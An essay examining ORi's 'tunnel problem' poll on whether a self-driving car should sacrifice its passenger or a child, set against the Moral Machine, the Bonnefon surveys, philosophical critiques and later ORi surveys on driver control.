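| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others do, Johanna lowers her risk by 1/6 by protecting herself. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up with a risk of 1/2 when they could all have had 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone. Gogoll and Müller proposed that the government require one setting, with the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

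Thoma points out that such a law need not violate autonomy. Johanna could agree to it for her own sake, as long as it binds everyone else too. But this depends on people facing similar risks. Someone who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks might do better under selfish settings, and so would have less reason to agree.

The argument also does not settle the tunnel problem. In the example, lives are saved only because one car holds more people than the other. The tunnel problem has one person on each side, so a rule to minimize deaths gives no answer. Gogoll and Müller could fairly reply that owners would not buy a setting just for tunnels. Someone who tells the car to put its passenger first may also want it to do so in the crash with five pedestrians.

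### How scholars cited the poll

Gogoll and Müller cited Millar's articles but not ORi's results. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) cites a 2014 work by Moon and others, probably the tunnel poll, as an example of a dilemma in which the car may kill its own passenger, not for its results.

*What should AI see?* (2022) uses Millar's comparison with informed consent, along with a European Commission expert group's advice to enable user choice and the need to involve the wider public, to argue that surveys have an important ethical role. Millar's argument only partly supports that conclusion. A survey can show designers which choices people disagree about, but medical consent comes from the individual patient, and other patients' answers can't replace it.

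*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Bracanović, makes the most substantial use of the figures. Bracanović opposes both personal and mandatory settings, and thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one human life over another. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, citing a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. He took the figure, which matches ORi's, from a 2017 work by Millar, who had used the remaining 36% to defend personal settings.

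The 64% result doesn't adequately support Bracanović's claim. He defines a selfish setting as one that saves the passengers even at the cost of a greater number of other people, but ORi's respondents were choosing between saving one person and saving another. Many of them also gave reasons other than self-interest, and few respondents to the July poll wanted cars to put passengers first as a general rule. Bracanović also cites research by Bonnefon and colleagues that comes much closer to supporting his claim. In that research, people agreed that everyone would be better off if cars minimized casualties, but had a personal incentive to ride in cars that protected them at all costs.

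## Is a forced choice between two deaths the right question to ask the public?

Some people reject the choice that a question like this offers. Peter Danielson of the University of British Columbia, who had run the earlier robot survey with Moon, examined these refusals in a 2015 study. He returned to that survey's question about the robot-controlled train, in which turning the train would kill one person to save five. Over about six years, 826 people took the survey, some through online advertisements and others in university classes. Only 37% said the robot should turn the train. The researcher John Mikhail had found that 90% would divert it when a human bystander had to decide.

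The 53-point gap probably overstates the effect of the robot, because Danielson's respondents could answer "neutral" and many did. In the results he published earlier with Moon, about 61% of those who took a side would have turned the train. That is well short of 90%, but the "no" votes are hard to interpret, because many people insisted that the train should simply stop, and some of them voted no.

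Many other respondents blamed the people on the tracks. Some opposed turning the train because they thought the five on the main track were at fault. Others supported it because they thought all six were at fault and only the number of people on each track mattered.

To find out whether the robot caused these reactions, Danielson looked at a survey in which a student, Erik Thulin, had put the ordinary trolley problem to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Almost half (36 of 73) chose a reason that avoided the dilemma, but nobody blamed the victims. Danielson then asked five classes who was responsible when a driverless car accidentally killed a child. Students most often chose a reason blaming the parents, the child or the car's maker, followed by one blaming the parents or guardians. But these groups were very small, and many students skipped the question.

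Danielson warned that his comparisons between surveys were his most tentative results. Thulin's question appeared among other philosophical puzzles, while the train question appeared among questions about military robots and robotic animals. Respondents could also see one another's reasons, so a small group could adopt whichever reason came first.

Both reactions also appear in the tunnel poll. Blaming the child was the most common reason for going straight, and some people who chose to swerve said the car should be able to slow down in time. But the child in Millar's scenario runs into the road, which gives people a reason to blame the child whether or not a human is driving. ORi had no version with a human driver, so its results can't show whether automation made people more likely to blame the child.

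### Two larger projects

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published a much larger investigation in *Science* in 2016, based on six online studies on Mechanical Turk. Association for Psychological Science's *The Murky Ethics of Driverless Cars* reports that in the first study, 182 people strongly agreed that it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers when this saved more lives overall. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the studies had nearly 2,000 participants in total, who thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally but would themselves prefer to buy one that put its occupants first.

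*MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) quotes a passage from the *Science* paper reporting that most people also disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimize casualties. Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that such a law might delay the adoption of autonomous cars enough to cost more lives than it saved. Some of the tunnel poll's respondents also worried about putting off buyers.

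Bonnefon and his colleagues asked separately what a car ought to do and which car people would want for themselves. ORi's tunnel poll combined these questions by asking only how the car should react. Someone who answered that the car should protect its buyer was thinking as a customer, while someone who wanted to give the child more years of life was making a moral judgment. The 64% for going straight therefore mixes both kinds of answer. It also doesn't contradict the approval of self-sacrificing cars in the *Science* studies, because those cars sacrificed their passengers to save a greater number of people, not just one.

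The Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016, was even larger. Edmond Awad led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan among his co-authors. Visitors to the website saw a cartoon of a driverless car about to crash and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of six characteristics of the possible victims (age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species) and one that was completely random. The software also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

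By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people had made nearly 40 million decisions on Moral Machine. They strongly preferred to save people over pets, groups over individuals, children over the elderly, and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, and had a milder preference for saving pedestrians over passengers. The victim in the tunnel problem is a child on foot, which favors swerving, but has also run into the road, which favors going straight, so these results don't predict an answer. Moral Machine visitors were as likely to have the car swerve as to let it continue, which is some reason to think that ORi's phrase "continue straight" did not sway many votes.

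The Moral Machine's great advantage over the tunnel poll is that the researchers randomly varied the scenarios, so they could estimate how much each characteristic mattered. They could also compare countries. Visitors gave the young the most priority in Latin America, less in Europe and North America, and the least in Asia, so a poll about a child might well come out differently in another country. But the researchers relied on volunteers, many of whom heard about the site from YouTubers such as PewDiePie. About three-quarters of the half a million who described themselves were male, and the most common age was 18. The tunnel poll's sample was of the same kind but far smaller.

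### What the dilemma leaves out

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, expected their lab meetings to be about choosing between passengers and pedestrians. As he recalled in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018), they instead discussed how a car should approach a crosswalk. He had thought that question was easy, but came to see everyday situations like this as much harder. His example was a recent crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

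A rule for crosswalks has to be specific, and a whole fleet of cars will apply it repeatedly. A car that slows down whenever anyone stands near the curb protects pedestrians but delays its passengers. A designer has to decide how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in safety, and that is a moral choice even if nobody dies in any particular case.

Himmelreich also objected to the dilemmas themselves. They require a car with too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. His second objection was that the problem calls for a political answer rather than a moral one, because people who disagree still have to share the roads. This applies less to the tunnel poll than to most such surveys, since ORi also asked who should decide. He did not object that the dilemmas are rare, because he thought some will happen with enough driving, and designers have to program the cars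 to do something.

In 2014, a truck driver's brakes failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, and he had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died, Scientific American reported.

A real car would usually have more than two options. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, suggested that the car in the tunnel could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, in the hope that the child moves just enough to survive. Respondents who wanted the car to slow down were also looking for a third option. Danielson called such answers wishful thinking, which is fair when the question rules them out, but building a car that can stop is better advice for an engineer than either of the answers ORi counted.

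In April 2014, before the tunnel poll, Moon drew on the elevator project in a Robohub article to suggest that making robots ethical might depend less on predetermined decisions than on robots communicating and negotiating with the people they meet. She wasn't writing about trolley problems, but a car approaching a crosswalk often has time to negotiate, even though one speeding towards a fallen child does not.

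### Should the public vote on it?

Hubert Etienne objects to settling such questions by counting votes, as Rigley (2022) summarizes in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*. Etienne argues that the Moral Machine's visitors were disproportionately tech-savvy and answered on their first reactions. He thinks that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce reasoned knowledge, and that people work out what is right by arguing with each other. Rigley is most convinced by Etienne's distinction between what people believe and what they ought to do.

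Etienne's objection applies to a system that members of the Moral Machine team built in 2017. It uses the answers of 1.3 million people to model the public's preferences, then combines those preferences to choose an outcome in a new dilemma. Its builders wrote that it could arguably make credible decisions about autonomous vehicles.

In a later article defending their surveys, Awad and his colleagues said that policy experts should make the rules, not a referendum, but that the experts still need to know what the public thinks. If experts can't agree, they may use public opinion as a tie-breaker, and if they overrule it, they should be ready to explain why. Germany shows how this might work. Its transport ministry adopted an ethics commission's recommendation that cars must not use age or gender to choose between victims, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors strongly favored sparing the young.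 Under the German rule, a car in the tunnel could not spare the child because of the child's age. A government that adopts such a rule would benefit from knowing beforehand that many people will dislike it.

The tunnel poll fits this more modest use of surveys fairly well. ORi asked for reasons, so an expert could see which objections a rule would have to address. But respondents didn't debate those reasons with one another, so the poll wasn't the collective reasoning Etienne has in mind.

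### Do the dilemmas frighten people?

Furey and Hill think the Moral Machine does harm. They argue that its scenarios mostly prompt people to count lives, which makes it look as though a moral car would sacrifice its owner's family for a larger group of strangers. Buyers then believe they must choose between a moral car and a safe one, and put off buying a technology that would prevent most crashes.

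They offer other cases to show that morality isn't just counting. Most people think you may refuse to turn a trolley away from five strangers if it would then kill your own four children. And a car that must hit one of two vehicles should not pick the one whose passenger is wearing a seatbelt merely because that passenger is more likely to survive. The seatbelt example makes the same point as ORi's question about the motorcyclist's helmet. The trolley example is weaker. A parent may favor her own children, but it doesn't follow that a manufacturer, which has no such relationship to them, may build that favoritism into a car.

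Furey and Hill also exaggerate how narrow the Moral Machine was. Its victims differed in many ways, including whether they were jaywalking. Their criticism does not apply to the tunnel problem, which has one life on each side.

Awad and his colleagues tested whether dilemmas put people off autonomous cars. They compared the attitudes of people who had and hadn't seen such dilemmas before, and measured the effect of seeing one for the first time. They found no statistical evidence that the dilemmas reduced people's trust in autonomous cars or excitement about them. Furey and Hill pointed mainly to the project's prominence, including in Google searches, which shows that many people heard of it but not that it scared them.

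The dilemmas may do more damage by taking up attention. *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, which ran on Robohub, as ORi's polls did, complains that journalists, regulators and academics asked its writer "who to kill" more often than any other question. An influential working group briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to automated driving.

### Do they stand for something real?

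The best reply to these criticisms is that cars make the same trade-off all the time in a less dramatic form. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist has to choose how much room to give each. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers a little safer but puts the cyclist at slightly more risk. Nobody notices one such decision, but over millions of miles the small risks add up to deaths.

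Awad and his colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary group of conventional cars that kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for autonomous cars would each reduce total deaths to 20. The author calculated the percentages in the table.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Fall in passenger deaths | Fall in cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | | |
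| Program A | 15 | 5 | 81% | 75% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 99% | 5% |

As in the tunnel, the total is the same either way, so the choice is about who bears the loss. But we can't infer from the tunnel poll which program people would prefer. Someone who voted to go straight because the child was at fault has no reason to favor Program B, since the cyclists have done nothing wrong. Someone who wanted the passenger always protected should favor it, but might change their mind on seeing that almost as many cyclists would die as before. Awad and his colleagues accept that answers to the simple dilemmas don't solve the statistical problem, but call those answers a starting point for studying it.

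They also defend the artificial setting because it lets a researcher change one thing at a time. Real crashes differ in so many ways at once that a researcher can't tell which difference changed people's minds. Patrick Lin made a similar defense to Scientific American, saying that most scientific experiments are contrived too.

That is a good defense of the Moral Machine but a poor one of the tunnel poll, because ORi didn't vary one detail at a time. The written reasons partly make up for this, since they suggest which details mattered to people.

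Other researchers have kept the experimental approach but tried to make the scenarios more realistic. NC State's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023) describes how Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues tested believable traffic situations in a pilot and planned to put them to thousands of people. They hoped eventually to use the answers in algorithms for autonomous vehicles. Etienne would presumably object to that use of the answers, however realistic the scenarios were.

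### What experts say when they have to choose

People who work on autonomous vehicles don't agree about these dilemmas either. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing the vehicles and three of whom worked for regulators. In one scenario, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. This is nearly the tunnel problem in reverse, because staying on course kills the occupant, and the pedestrian is where pedestrians should be. In the other, the choice is between two pedestrians standing in the road.

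The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people or making someone younger, to try to shift each expert's opinion. Across the two scenarios, 17 experts cited the number of lives, 10 the rules of the road, and 10 who was responsible for the risk. Five said it mattered whether the victims were good people.

In the boulder scenario, eight experts would not give up the view that the occupant should bear the danger because the occupant had chosen to travel by car. Some respondents to the tunnel poll had made the same argument for swerving. One expert applied the argument even to children in the car, reasoning that their parents had accepted the risk for them. Only three experts insisted on protecting the occupant regardless of the details.

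Comparing those three with the 64% in the tunnel poll would be a mistake. The pedestrian on the pavement had broken no rule, and the interviewers asked different experts different follow-up questions, so the counts don't measure how common each opinion is. Milford and colleagues also found many of their experts through personal contacts, mainly in Western countries.

Six of the experts gave evasive answers even when the interviewers pressed them. One said, "The car does not only have these two options," and another started working out whether the car could brake in time. Danielson's respondents had reacted the same way to the train, so not understanding the technology isn't the only reason people resist the question.

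### What the pollsters did next

By 2016, Millar and Moon were writing about how the wording of a survey can bias its results. Their *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* looked at polls on military robots and distinguished questions about a technology from questions about one use of it. If a pollster asks whether the government should use autonomous weapons to guard against terrorism, people can answer by thinking only about terrorism. Millar and Moon illustrated this by replacing the weapons with "phased cyclotrons", since respondents could still answer without any idea what a phased cyclotron was.

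They applied this to a 2012 poll on drone strikes against terrorist suspects, which the *Washington Post* had reported under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones". They thought the poll mainly showed that Americans approved of killing the suspects. They also warned that mentioning terrorists could make respondents angry and vengeful, and that describing a robot as a protector could make respondents more sympathetic to it.

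The wording and order of questions could also have influenced answers to Moon's own earlier survey. Its question about remote-controlled drones mentioned keeping pilots out of danger, and it always came before the question about autonomous ones. ORi's 2015 poll on autonomous weapons had a similar weakness, because respondents had to consider a list of arguments for and against the weapons before saying whether anyone should develop them. Millar and Moon admitted that they didn't know how much such effects mattered in practice. In one experiment they discussed, another researcher randomly swapped "robotic weapons" for "lethal robots", and the change made no difference.

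The tunnel poll's question about whether a driver should die to save a child does badly on their test, because people can answer it without thinking about automation, and the child's death is the kind of detail that stirs up emotion. The question about who should determine the response does well, because it is about the technology itself. In an ordinary car, only the driver can determine the response.

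ORi's later research on cars was mostly about control. ORi began working with the Korea Transport Institute, a government research agency, in 2017, according to its *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars*. ORi's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* (2020) reports a survey that asked 1,252 Americans and 500 South Koreans whether a driver should be able to override automatic emergency braking, even if this made a collision more likely. Among Americans, 49% said yes, compared with 36% of South Koreans, almost 40% of whom were unsure. This is a practical version of the question about who should decide, since drivers could already buy cars with automatic emergency braking. ORi's *Internal Sensors* (2018) reports another survey, about sensors inside the car and the balance between safety and privacy.

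In 2018, ORi also interviewed 23 Canadians with driver's licenses, most of them under 36, whom it found mainly through social media and word of mouth. Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018) lists the 15 prepared questions. They cover how people travel, how far they trust automated features, what data a car may collect, and who is responsible after a crash, but not who should die in one.

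Many interviewees did not want to take over from an automated feature as long as it was safe, which surprised ORi. Some thought humans react too slowly, and others were happy to give up control if it made everyone on the road safer. They worried more about what happens when control returns to the driver, and about drivers who stop paying attention because the car does part of the driving.
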